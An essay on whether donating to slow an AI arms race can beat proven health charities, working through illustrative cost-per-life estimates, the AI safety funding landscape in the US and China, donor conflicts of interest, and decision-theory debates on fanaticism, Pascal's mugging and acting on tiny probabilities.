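MacAskill rejects the criticism that effective altruists rely only on randomised trials. No trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, so estimating it requires theoretical models and careful argument. A donor who excludes a problem because nobody can measure the results of working on it is in effect valuing that work at zero, which is probably a poor estimate when the problem might kill a billion people.

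The political theorist Rob Reich makes a related argument in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with Alexander Berger, who runs the large funder Coefficient Giving. Reich says that foundations can wait longer for results than businesses or politicians, and that they waste this advantage if they demand measurable results within a year. Coefficient makes many grants on the assumption that perhaps 1 per cent will produce all the value, an approach it calls hits-based giving. The research behind the Nunn-Lugar law would count as a hit.

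But Berger also defends measurement. He says much of philanthropy has such weak feedback that it is easy to repeat the same thing every year without learning whether it works. Suppose a funder starts ten programmes at equal cost, and two of them do all the good. If the funder can measure results, it can move the money to those two and do five times as much good per dollar. If it can't, it keeps funding the other eight, whose staff may sincerely report that the work is going well. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, has used national surveys to check the effect of bed nets it helped distribute, but nobody has an equivalent survey for dialogues.

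This is a good reason to value work on an arms race by the average result of all its programmes, including the ones that fail, and not to expect that average to improve much over time. It isn't a reason to value the work at zero. Some of the work also provides feedback, since engineers can test an inspection method.

Even measured results are somewhat uncertain. GiveWell estimates that vitamin A supplements save a life for between $1,000 and $8,500, depending on the location. It reads 11 large trials as showing about a 20 per cent reduction in child deaths, but calls the case for the programme much less straightforward than it first seems. In November 2026 GiveWell began recommending that donors choose its All Grants Fund, which pays for pilots and research as well as its best-proven charities.

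### What does it cost to save a life?

In the illustrative example, a $1 million gift added a 1 in 11,500 chance of success. Suppose success means an agreement that lowers the risk of a catastrophe killing one billion people by one percentage point. The agreement then saves 10 million lives on average, so the gift saves

10,000,000 / 11,500 ≈ 870 lives,

at about $1,150 each. This assumes that p, the chance that the problem is soluble at a cost somewhere in the assumed range, is 0.3. If p is ten times lower, a life costs about $11,500.

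The table compares this with GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), which gives average costs for grants made from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Slowing a race, p = 0.3 | $1,150 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 |
| Slowing a race, p = 0.03 | $11,500 |
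| Slowing a race, p = 0.003 | $115,000 |

Donating to reduce the arms race is a better choice than all four charities if p is above about 10 per cent, and a worse choice than all four if p is below about 6 per cent. Between those values, it is better than some of them and worse than others.

A donor who thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.03 or 0.003 should average the lives saved in the three cases, not the costs per life. Donating $1 million would save 870, 87 or 9 lives, an average of about 320, so a life costs about $3,100. This is slightly cheaper than vitamin A supplements. Averaging the three costs would wrongly give about $43,000 per life.

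However, about 90 per cent of those expected lives come from the most optimistic case. If the donor gives that case a one in ten chance instead of one in three, and divides the rest evenly between the other two, the cost rises to about $7,700 and all four health charities do better.

### What would reverse the ranking?

The next table starts from $1,150 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost per life saved |
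|---|---|
| The agreement lowers the risk by a tenth of a point | $11,500 |
| The catastrophe would kill 100 million people | $11,500 |
| Others spend $5 billion by the deadline, not $500 million | $11,500 |
| Others spend only $50 million | $120 |
| Opponents undo half of the work | $2,300 |
| The gift is three quarters as likely to cause an equal harm as to do good | $4,600 |

Several moderate changes can have the same effect as one large one. If the donor halves p, halves the reduction in risk and assumes that opponents undo half the work, the cost is $9,200.

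The age of the people saved makes a smaller difference. The health charities mostly save young children, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average catastrophe victim would lose 40, the $1,150 is equivalent to about $1,700 per child saved.

The health charities' costs are also changing. GiveWell lowered its minimum standard for grants in 2026 from 8 to 6 on its own scale, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). If the cost of saving a life rose in proportion, the four charities would save a life for $4,700 to $7,300, and work on the race would match them at a p of 5 to 7 per cent. This adjustment is rough because the standard applies to the least effective grant GiveWell will make, not the average one.

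The estimate for the arms race is also less reliable than the one for proven charities. GiveWell says that 70,000 hours of research a year support its recommendations, whereas the numbers for the race are invented. A donor who compares many causes will tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated, much as the most optimistic donor determines the outcome in the unilateralist's curse, and this risk is greatest where estimates are least reliable. At $1,150 per life, reducing the race looks about four times as cost-effective as a charity that saves a life for $4,500. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, the true advantage is probably smaller and may not exist. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone should act on such small chances.

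### Counting future generations

A catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. One that killed one billion people would leave more than seven billion alive, and they would probably recover. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that they never recover, and that a trillion people would otherwise live in the future. The expected loss is then 11 billion lives instead of one billion, and the cost per life saved by work on the race falls from $1,150 to about $105.

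On these numbers the race beats all four health charities if p is above about 1 per cent. At p = 0.003 it still costs about $10,500 per life, so even a trillion future people don't make up for such pessimism about whether the problem is soluble. A large enough future population would, of course. (A child saved from malaria may have descendants too, but is unlikely to affect how long humanity lasts.)

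Cause neutrality doesn't settle whether to count future people. MacAskill's definition allows for different views about population, including the view that it is no loss if someone never comes to exist. In the Asterisk conversation, Reich says much of what people claim about events 300 years away is guesswork.

Counting future generations also changes which causes the donor should compare with reducing arms races. Pandemic prevention and technical AI safety research may lower the risk of extinction too, so they become stronger alternatives than mosquito nets. Tomasik's suspicion in 2013 that technical safety research had higher expected value than international cooperation then matters more than GiveWell's figures.

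### Who is already paying?

ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, including everything from laboratory research to policy, and predicts well over $1 billion by next year. Nobody seems to publish a separate total for coordination between rivals. Todd estimated in 2024 that donors gave $30 million a year to reducing nuclear risk after MacArthur left the field, between a twentieth and an eighth of the AI safety figure.

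The best-known large funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Tuna told Stanford PACS that it also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Coefficient gave over $1 billion in total that year, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. It has committed $1 billion for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations.

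Coefficient's AI grants include $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It has also committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align AI with human interests, according to the Observer. The full amount would be 1,600 times the grant that Founders Pledge reported for the Brookings dialogue. Technical research costs more than meetings, so the difference doesn't prove that dialogues are short of money. But coordination could easily be much more neglected than AI safety as a whole.

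Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that planned share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10 per cent of that each year, it would come to roughly $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

Reich doubts that they will give so quickly. Wealthy people have usually given only 1 or 1.5 per cent a year, he says, and private foundations need to pay out only 5 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would produce about $4 billion a year, and 5 per cent about $19 billion. Many donors will also use donor-advised funds, accounts that provide an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for giving the money away. Berger replies that these funds pay out about 20 per cent a year on average. Both men regard the total as highly uncertain, and Berger points out that it depends on the value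 of two companies.

Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' own valuations. If their shares fell, funding for that scrutiny would shrink, but the companies might still race, perhaps with fewer precautions because they had less cash.

One per cent of $40 billion would add $400 million a year to spending on coordination. Total spending could then reach $5 billion before a deadline more than a decade away, raising the cost per life in the example to $11,500. The health charities will also become less cost-effective as new donors arrive. Coefficient Giving is spending more on them now partly because it expects saving a life to cost more later. But it also thinks returns on GiveWell's grants fall more slowly than returns on its own other health work, and GiveWell hopes to grant at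 least $2.5 billion for malaria between 2027 and 2032. A few hundred million dollars would probably change a small field like coordination much more.

### The shortage of money in China

An agreement between the United States and China needs experts on both sides, but ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety organisations in China have almost no money. China has many potential large donors, including 539 billionaires according to Forbes. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of the Chinese donations went to established causes such as health and education.

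The law also makes independent work difficult. China's Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another law passed that year requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Many Chinese non-profits had been getting 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad, but within a few years about the same share came from within China.

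As a result, most Chinese work on AI safety takes place in state-backed institutions that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has a safety programme but also builds AI models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is a network of people who already work elsewhere, and it has no budget or staff of its own. A graduate who worries about AI risk can make a career of working on it in London or San Francisco, but ChinaTalk describes such work in China as more of a hobby.

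A field this poor looks extremely neglected, but a foreign donor can do little about it if no approved partner will take the money. The shortage may also limit what a donor achieves at home, because another American specialist adds less to a dialogue if there are few Chinese specialists to talk to. Joint meetings in other countries are probably easier to fund than a new institute in Beijing. On the other hand, Chinese participants who work for state-backed bodies may find it easier to reach officials.

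### What does a small donor add?

In the example, $1,000 buys a 1 in 11.5 million chance of success, at the same cost per life as a $1 million gift. In practice, $1,000 won't pay for a conference, so it makes a difference only if it happens to be the gift that lets an organisation hold one or hire somebody. A donor who can't tell when that will happen should count the average effect, which is still proportional to the gift. The same $1,000 would buy about 170 mosquito nets at GiveWell's price of $6 each, so a donor to a health charity at least knows what the money bought.

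A large funder might also have filled the gap anyway, but displacing it does little harm if it spends the money it saves well. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a large funder would have paid for the same project, and that it spends the savings on health charities at $4,500 per life. The small donor's gift then costs about $1,800 per life instead of $1,150. If the chance is 90 per cent, it costs about $3,500, because most of the gift has in effect gone to health charities. If the large funder would have wasted the savings, the cost per life is $2,300 at a 50 per cent chance and $11,500 at 90 per cent.

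Other funders' reactions also affect how much a donation to a health charity achieves. GiveWell (2024) adjusts its cost per life saved for these reactions, so a donor should make a similar adjustment for work on arms races before comparing the two.

Small donors could do the most good with projects that large funders can't or won't support, unless those funders refused because they feared harm. If a project needs money from people with no connection to the AI industry, a hundred small gifts may be worth more than one large grant.

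### Private money in foreign policy

Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence. He thinks this exercise of power deserves scrutiny more than gratitude, especially when donors try to change public policy. The objection is at least as strong for foreign policy, which he and Berger were not discussing. A treaty applies to everyone in a country, and most of them had no say in who paid for the campaign behind it. Diplomacy is also often private, which makes a donor's influence hard to see.

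Reich's remedy is for donors to pay for long experiments and then ask a democratic public to adopt the successful ones. Verification research fits this well, because a legislature can use the results or ignore them. The Nunn-Lugar research fits too, since Congress voted on the bill. An unofficial dialogue that carries messages between governments fits less well, and secret funding for a campaign doesn't fit at all.

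Berger finds Reich's standard too demanding. He sees large gifts as much like small ones, because in both cases people are trying to improve the world according to their own values. He also points out that some people have no vote in decisions that affect them. Children who need a malaria vaccine, for example, can't vote in American elections. Neither can most of the people whom an American arms race endangers. An unelected donor who speaks up for them could still make the decision more representative. Even if philanthropists stayed out, voters wouldn't decide alone, because companies that profit from racing can lobby governments.

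### Donors with a stake in the race

The Observer describes how some of the people paying to reduce the dangers of AI made their money by building it or investing in it. Suppose a donor has $10 billion in AI shares, and a pause in AI development would cut their price by 20 per cent. The donor would lose $2 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Even an honest donor might prefer research on making AI safer to research on how to stop its development. Organisations that hope for the money may avoid proposing anything that would upset such donors.

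Berger told Smith that Coefficient is not the "Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes of people who run AI companies. But the interview also describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Coefficient's planning depends partly on future gifts from AI wealth. Coefficient could better show its independence by publishing what it gives to proposals that would make AI companies less valuable.

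In these donors' defence, Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when few others would, and Berger says that Redwood would not exist without philanthropic support. Amodei called for a slowdown while running Anthropic, so a stake doesn't always determine what someone supports. Donors can reduce their conflict of interest by selling their shares before choosing grants, or by letting people without shares choose.

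### People to whom a donor owes more

Many people think they have special duties to particular people, such as their children, their neighbours or anyone they have harmed. An American might feel that their country owes something to people who lived near its nuclear test sites, and give to them even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. A cause-neutral donor would send the money elsewhere. MacAskill acknowledges that effective altruists are unlikely to put right an injustice when leaving it alone would do more good. A critic could fairly count this as a strong reason to reject the whole approach.

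He replies that effective altruism is a project and doesn't claim to cover everything a person ought to do. People can meet their obligations to family and neighbours first, then be neutral with whatever they have set aside for doing good. This reply works well for duties that cost a fixed amount, such as repaying a debt. It is less convincing if someone's duty to their community extends to all their giving.

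Special duties can count for or against the proven charities. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if the deaths in the catastrophe were spread evenly, work on reducing the arms race would save an American life for a little under $30,000. The four health charities save almost no American lives. A donor who cared only about compatriots would prefer work on the arms race to all four, even with a p of 0.003, though a domestic cause might be better still. Someone who feels a duty to help children who are dying now would choose the health charities.

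### Dividing the money

People who accept cause neutrality still disagree about which causes it favours. In a 2017 survey of effective altruists that MacAskill cites, 41 per cent named extreme poverty as a top priority, 16 per cent named AI and 10 per cent named other threats to humanity's survival. One response is worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget between different sets of beliefs about what matters and which evidence to trust.

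Suppose a donor with $1 million gives equal weight to two worldviews. On the first, only measured results count and work on reducing the arms race is worthless. On the second, that work saves a life for every $1,150. Giving the full $1 million to arms race work then saves about 435 lives on average, while giving it to a health charity that saves a life for every $4,500 saves about 220 on either view. Splitting the money evenly saves about 330 on average, over 100 fewer than giving it all to arms race work. If the donor gives the second worldview less than about 26 per cent of the weight, all the money should go to the health charity.

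A donor who only wants to maximise expected lives saved therefore has no reason to divide a small gift. They might still divide it because they would hate to have achieved nothing, or because the worldviews rest on different values that nobody can convert into a common unit. Both reasons are understandable, but neither determines what the proportions should be.

Large funders have a better reason, because their own spending lowers the returns. In the example, the cost per life rises in proportion to total spending, from $1,150 at $500 million to $4,500 at about $2 billion. A large funder should therefore spend about $1.5 billion on reducing the race before turning to health charities. If p is 0.1, it should stop after about $150 million, and if p is 0.03, it shouldn't fund this work at all.

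Coefficient divides its 2026 budget in roughly this way, with about half going to GiveWell's recommendations. According to Coefficient Giving, Berger considers those grants a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, while a colleague thinks the ordinary comparison of returns already accounts for that benefit. Someone with $1,000 can take the large funders' division as given and put the whole sum wherever they think those funders have given too little.

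## Is it rational to act on a very small chance of success?

In the illustrative example, a $1 million gift to slow a race saves about 870 lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. It has a 1 in 11,500 chance of securing an agreement, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The chance that the gift prevents a catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 1.15 million. A health charity that saves a life for every $4,500 would almost certainly save about 220 people with the same money. Is it reasonable to give that up for so small a chance?

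### Going by the average

Acting on a very small chance of success is rational if rational people maximise expected value. The figure of 870 already accounts for the near-certainty of failure, so raising that as a separate objection would count it twice. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, accepts that maximising expected value can favour options that will predictably lose, but defends the rule anyway.

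Some funders already act on small chances of success. Holden Karnofsky described hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He considers a grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as promising as one that is certain to prevent 500, and he is open to projects more than 90 per cent likely to fail. His examples of hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and the early work on the contraceptive pill, which Katharine McCormick funded.

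He acknowledges that this list leaves out the failures. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's updated version of the essay, describes a few disappointments. The organization's grants for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a mosquito population, have not yet saved anyone from malaria. The organization also paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but most of the proposed government funding never came.

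A funder who makes 100 separate grants, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, is almost certain to have at least one succeed. If each has a 1 in 11,500 chance instead, the chance of any success is below 1 per cent. It would take about 8,000 such gifts, costing $8 billion, to have an even chance of at least one agreement. Those gifts would also have to go to different arms races, because gifts to the same race mostly succeed or fail together. A foundation can therefore defend its 10 per cent grants by its record over a decade, but a donor trying to reduce an arms race has to rely on an average over far more gifts than they will ever make.

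### An argument for fanaticism

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats any certain smaller good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) starts with a donor who has $2,000. The money could save one person from malaria for certain, or pay for research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value however small the chance is. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research conflicts strongly with his intuition, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

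One of his arguments, which he credits to the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead, doesn't assume that anyone should maximise expected value.

1. Start with saving one life for certain.
2. A 99.9999 per cent chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better, because the gain is enormous and the loss of certainty is slight.
3. The same is true at every later step. Whatever the prize and its probability, some larger prize would make up for cutting the probability by another one part in a million.
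4. If each option is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.
5. After enough steps the probability is as small as you like, so a tiny chance of a vast good is better than saving one life for certain.

Reaching a probability of 1 in 1.15 million takes about 14 million steps. Most people who reject the conclusion reject step 3, and say that at some point no prize is large enough to make up for a slight fall in probability. Wilkinson concedes that this may seem a minor drawback.

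He then argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept at least one of two odd results. The first is that their ranking of two gambles may change when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. The second is that, at some probability, they must consider an astronomical benefit no better than a trivial one that is very slightly more likely. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism are problems only for the less plausible moderate views, and that the others are problems for fanatics too.

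The donor doesn't have to decide whether fanaticism is true, because it is a claim about every probability above zero, including 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Someone can reject it and still prefer a 1 in 1.15 million chance of saving a billion people to saving 220 people for certain.

### Pascal's mugging

The standard story against fanaticism is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep such a promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal gains 100 days and loses one, so he hands over the wallet.

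Most people think Pascal has made a mistake. The mugger can always promise more days, and he has offered almost no evidence for any of them. The race example differs in both respects. A catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive, and anyone can examine the steps by which the gift might help, such as the cost of an agreement and how much others are spending.

The resemblance grows if the donor counts future generations. Suppose the donor thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that the problem can be solved at a cost in the assumed range, and suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity would never recover from the catastrophe. Work on the arms race would still be as cost-effective as a charity that saves a life for $4,500 if about 8 billion billion people would otherwise live in the future. Some writers on the long-term future use larger numbers. A donor who gives for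 this reason is relying on something close to fanaticism. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates this with a man in a pub who gets a pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's future.

### Ignoring tiny chances

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He warns that they may otherwise needlessly end up poor and close to death. According to Wilkinson, Monton reasons that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for the rare wins to make up for the losses.

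Wilkinson finds this more convincing for people's own lives than for moral choices, because how the world goes depends on many people's decisions. Suppose 10,000 donors can each either save one person for certain or take a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000. If they all choose the certain option, they save 10,000 people. If they all gamble, they save 20,000 on average, with only about a 3 per cent chance of saving fewer than 10,000. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would choose to maximise expected value across a series of decisions. But 10,000 people who donate to reducing the same arms race share one outcome, so their wins and losses don't average out.

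People who would ignore tiny chances disagree about what counts as tiny. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he lets people choose their own threshold within reason. The $1 million gift's chance of preventing a catastrophe is below Buffon's threshold. But even a one-cent gift, with a chance of about 1 in 115 trillion, is above the one Monton suggests. Monton's argument, the leading modern case for ignoring tiny probabilities, is therefore no objection to the $1 million gift.

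Any cut-off for ignoring small probabilities also has problems. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the top prize is $20,000, each result has a chance of about 1 in 20,000. Someone who ignored every result less likely than 1 in 10,000 would see no reason to play, although they would win about $10,000 on average and could lose at most a dollar.

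A related difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely you describe it. An agreement may have a 10 per cent chance, but an agreement signed at 3.14 on a particular Tuesday has almost none. One remedy is to group all outcomes of equal value. This works for the agreement, but not for Pruss's game, where every result has a different value. Pruss thinks the idea can be repaired, but Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, is less hopeful. He argues that anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a way to tell which ones are safe to ignore, and that one kind of procedure for doing this leads back to the fanatical verdicts.

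Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that a cut-off also makes people indifferent to differences between chances below it. A donor who ignored chances below 1 in 10,000 would see no reason to prefer a 1 in 11,500 chance of an agreement to a 1 in 11 million chance at the same price.

Another way to justify refusing the mugger is to let each extra life add less value than the one before, so that no promise is worth more than some limit. A donor who thought saving a billion people was less than about 250 million times as good as saving one would then choose the health charity. But on this view, the value of saving someone now would depend on how many good lives there had already been, including those in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds it absurd that a donor might need to consult an Egyptologist, and he seems right about this.

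### Is one in a million tiny?

The table compares the gift's chance of success with other small chances. The figure for voting is an average for the 2008 American presidential election, from Gelman, Silver and Edlin's *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012). The figure for crossing a road comes from a rough British estimate in *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, which assumes that failing to look makes a serious injury 100 times more likely.

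| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| The $1 million gift secures an agreement | 1 in 11,500 |
| Crossing a road once without looking causes a serious injury | 1 in 130,000 |
| The $1 million gift prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 1.15 million |
| One vote decides the election | 1 in 60 million |
| A $1,000 gift prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 1.15 billion |
| Pascal's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

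Nobody thinks it is fanatical to look before crossing a road, or to vote partly because the result matters to millions of people. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* defends work on unlikely catastrophes by comparing it to voting. These comparisons have limits, since people also vote out of duty or loyalty, and looking both ways requires no sacrifice, whereas the donor gives up 220 lives. Still, the examples show that people don't generally treat chances of this size as zero.

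When people ignore very small chances, they are often making a mistake. In studies that Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. So the feeling that a one in a million chance can't matter is weak evidence that it doesn't.

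*Some thoughts on fanaticism* disputes the comparison with safety precautions. Someone who puts on a seatbelt for one long drive may be following a general policy. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is worth guarding against, so the habit doesn't show that people would make large sacrifices for a one in a million chance. This is a fair point. Even a donor who gave $40 million before the deadline, instead of $1 million, would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of securing the agreement, and 1 in 30,000 of preventing a catastrophe. The donor's policy is comparable to wearing a seatbelt only if a whole group follows it.

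### One gift and the whole effort

If an agreement could cost anywhere from $50 million to $50 billion, the $500 million that others will spend has a 10 per cent chance of securing one. The whole effort then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which hardly anyone would call negligible when a billion lives are at stake.

Ignoring small chances when judging each gift separately can therefore lead a group to abandon something that every member thinks worthwhile. It also makes the decision depend on how the money is divided among donors. Suppose donors ignore any chance of success below 1 in 10,000. Two donors with $1 million each would both refuse to give, but one donor with $2 million would have a chance of about 1 in 5,800 and could give, even though the arms race is the same in both cases.

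The philosopher Petra Kosonen discusses an argument that people should ignore extinction risk because each person's chance of affecting it is too small to count. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she rejects this argument even assuming that people should ignore tiny probabilities.

A donor should decide whether to give based on the marginal chance, which is how much one more gift raises the effort's chance of success. If 500 gifts of $1 million together give the effort a 10 per cent chance, the average is 1 in 5,000 per gift, but another gift adds only 1 in 11,500, because returns diminish. The chance of the whole effort is useful for judging whether the project is a long shot.

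Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely event, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round it down to zero. This is a better argument than a fixed cut-off, which requires the rules of choice to change at some arbitrary probability. But the objection is weaker here because nobody estimated the 1 in 11,500 directly. It comes from spreading a belief about the whole effort's chance of success over many dollars. The donor should therefore ask whether the evidence supports something like a 10 per cent chance for the whole effort. If all they have is a hunch that success isn't impossible, they have a much better reason to round down.

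### Shrinking a rough estimate

Even if small chances count, the estimate of 870 lives may be too high. Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors should combine any rough estimate with what they already know about how much good such gifts usually do. For example, a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

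Suppose the prior, or the donor's belief before seeing the estimate, is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate is x, and its error has a standard deviation of e. The combined estimate is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

Each number counts in proportion to its precision, so a very rough estimate hardly moves the prior. (Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, a decade before he ran Anthropic.)

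Suppose a donor believes that a $1 million gift to a carefully chosen charity saves 100 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 100.

| Gift | First estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health charity | 220 lives | 50 | 196 lives |
| Slowing a race, very rough estimate | 870 lives | 870 | 110 lives |
| Slowing a race, better estimate | 870 lives | 200 | 254 lives |

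Donating to reduce the arms race looks about four times as good as donating to the health charity at first, but worse after the adjustment if the estimate is very rough. Halving the 870 to be cautious wouldn't have changed the ranking. Karnofsky warns against improvised discounts like this, because their size may have nothing to do with how unreliable the estimate is.

The formula also shows why Pascal should refuse the mugger. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's claim of X has an error as large as X, the combined estimate is X/(X² + 1). A promise of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a promise of 1,000 only about 0.001, so Pascal has less reason to pay as the promise grows.

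In the comments on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but said this corrects how people calculate expected value and is no argument against maximising it. He also objected to using the bell curve in cases like the mugging. A bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 100 treats a gift that saves 870 lives as practically impossible, whatever the evidence. But the history of philanthropy includes a few results far beyond the average, such as the deal that turned the uranium from 20,000 warheads into reactor fuel after a workshop in Washington. A prior that allows for rare successes of this size shrinks the estimate much less than a bell curve does.

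Nobody knows the right prior, and the choice of prior makes a large difference. Another commenter, David Barry, considered a charity with an estimated cost of $100 per life saved and assumed this put it at the edge of the best 5 per cent of similar charities. If costs among the middle 95 per cent of those charities vary by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost is about $4,500 per life, but if they vary by only a factor of 10, it is about $260.

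A donor can also shrink an estimate too much. A donor who has averaged over optimistic and pessimistic views of whether the problem can be solved has already allowed for that doubt, and should adjust only for what the average left out. Coefficient Giving says uncertainty doesn't always mean that the true value is below the estimate, but it suspects that its models overestimate more often than they underestimate, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants. That seems sensible for arms races too, because most published estimates come from people who want to slow them.

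### Wanting to make a difference

Some donors would accept all of this and still choose the health charity, because they can't bear to have achieved nothing. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill distinguish the desire to make a difference oneself from benevolence, which they take to be a desire for the world to go better. The two usually favour the same acts, but they can conflict when a donor dislikes taking risks with how much difference they personally make.

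Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an existing programme saves 100 people (heads) or nobody (tails). A donor can either add a clinic that saves 10 more people whichever way the coin lands, or replace the programme with a new one that does best on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 saved | 0 saved |
| Add the clinic | 110 saved | 10 saved |
| Replace the programme | 11 saved | 111 saved |

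A donor who wants to be sure of having helped will add the clinic, because replacing the programme might leave 89 more people dead than doing nothing. But adding the clinic gives an even chance of 110 or 10 people saved in total, while replacing the programme gives an even chance of 111 or 11. Anyone who cares only about how many people live, and not about who caused it, should replace the programme.

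Wanting a visible result isn't irrational, and a donor who gets one may keep giving for longer. But the people at risk have no reason to care which donor made the difference. If a donor would be glad to see a stranger fund work to reduce arms races instead of a health charity, but wouldn't do it with their own money, their reluctance probably comes from wanting to be the one who gets a result.

### When the odds themselves are unknown

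Unlike the donor in the example, a real donor doesn't know the odds. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that two probabilities of 50 per cent may deserve different treatment if the reasoning behind one is less reliable. Economists call a preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion".

Daniel Ellsberg published the classic illustration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities can explain this. If they prefer the first urn when red wins, they should think the second has fewer than 50 red balls, and if they also prefer the first when black wins, they should think the second has fewer than 50 black ones. Both can't be true of an urn that holds 100 balls.

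Some theorists conclude that these people are irrational. Others would let a person use a range of probabilities, and perhaps judge each option by the least favourable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory. If the chance that the problem can be solved is somewhere between 0.3 and 30 per cent, a donor who uses the lowest figure expects the gift to save about 9 lives and chooses the health charity.

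But the case in which the donor achieves least may not be the case that is worst for the world. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is between 1 and 20 per cent, and that an agreement would remove a tenth of it. With a 1 in 11,500 chance of securing the agreement, the gift saves about 87 lives on average if the risk is 1 per cent and about 1,740 if it is 20 per cent. A donor who mainly fears achieving little will assume the lower risk and choose the health charity, which saves 220 lives, while one who mainly fears for the world will assume the higher risk and donate to reducing the arms race. So ambiguity aversion is a reason to prefer proven charities only if it is partly an aversion to making no difference.

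### What if nobody can tell whether slowing a race is good?

So far the direction of the effect has been clear, and only its size has been uncertain. Cluelessness means having no basis for saying whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. An example of the simple form is helping somebody across a road, which delays the traffic by a few seconds and so may change when some couples conceive and therefore who is born. One of those people might become a tyrant, but that could just as easily happen if you walked on, so the possibilities cancel out. Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss because there are real reasons to expect one act to have much better long-run effects and real reasons to expect the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

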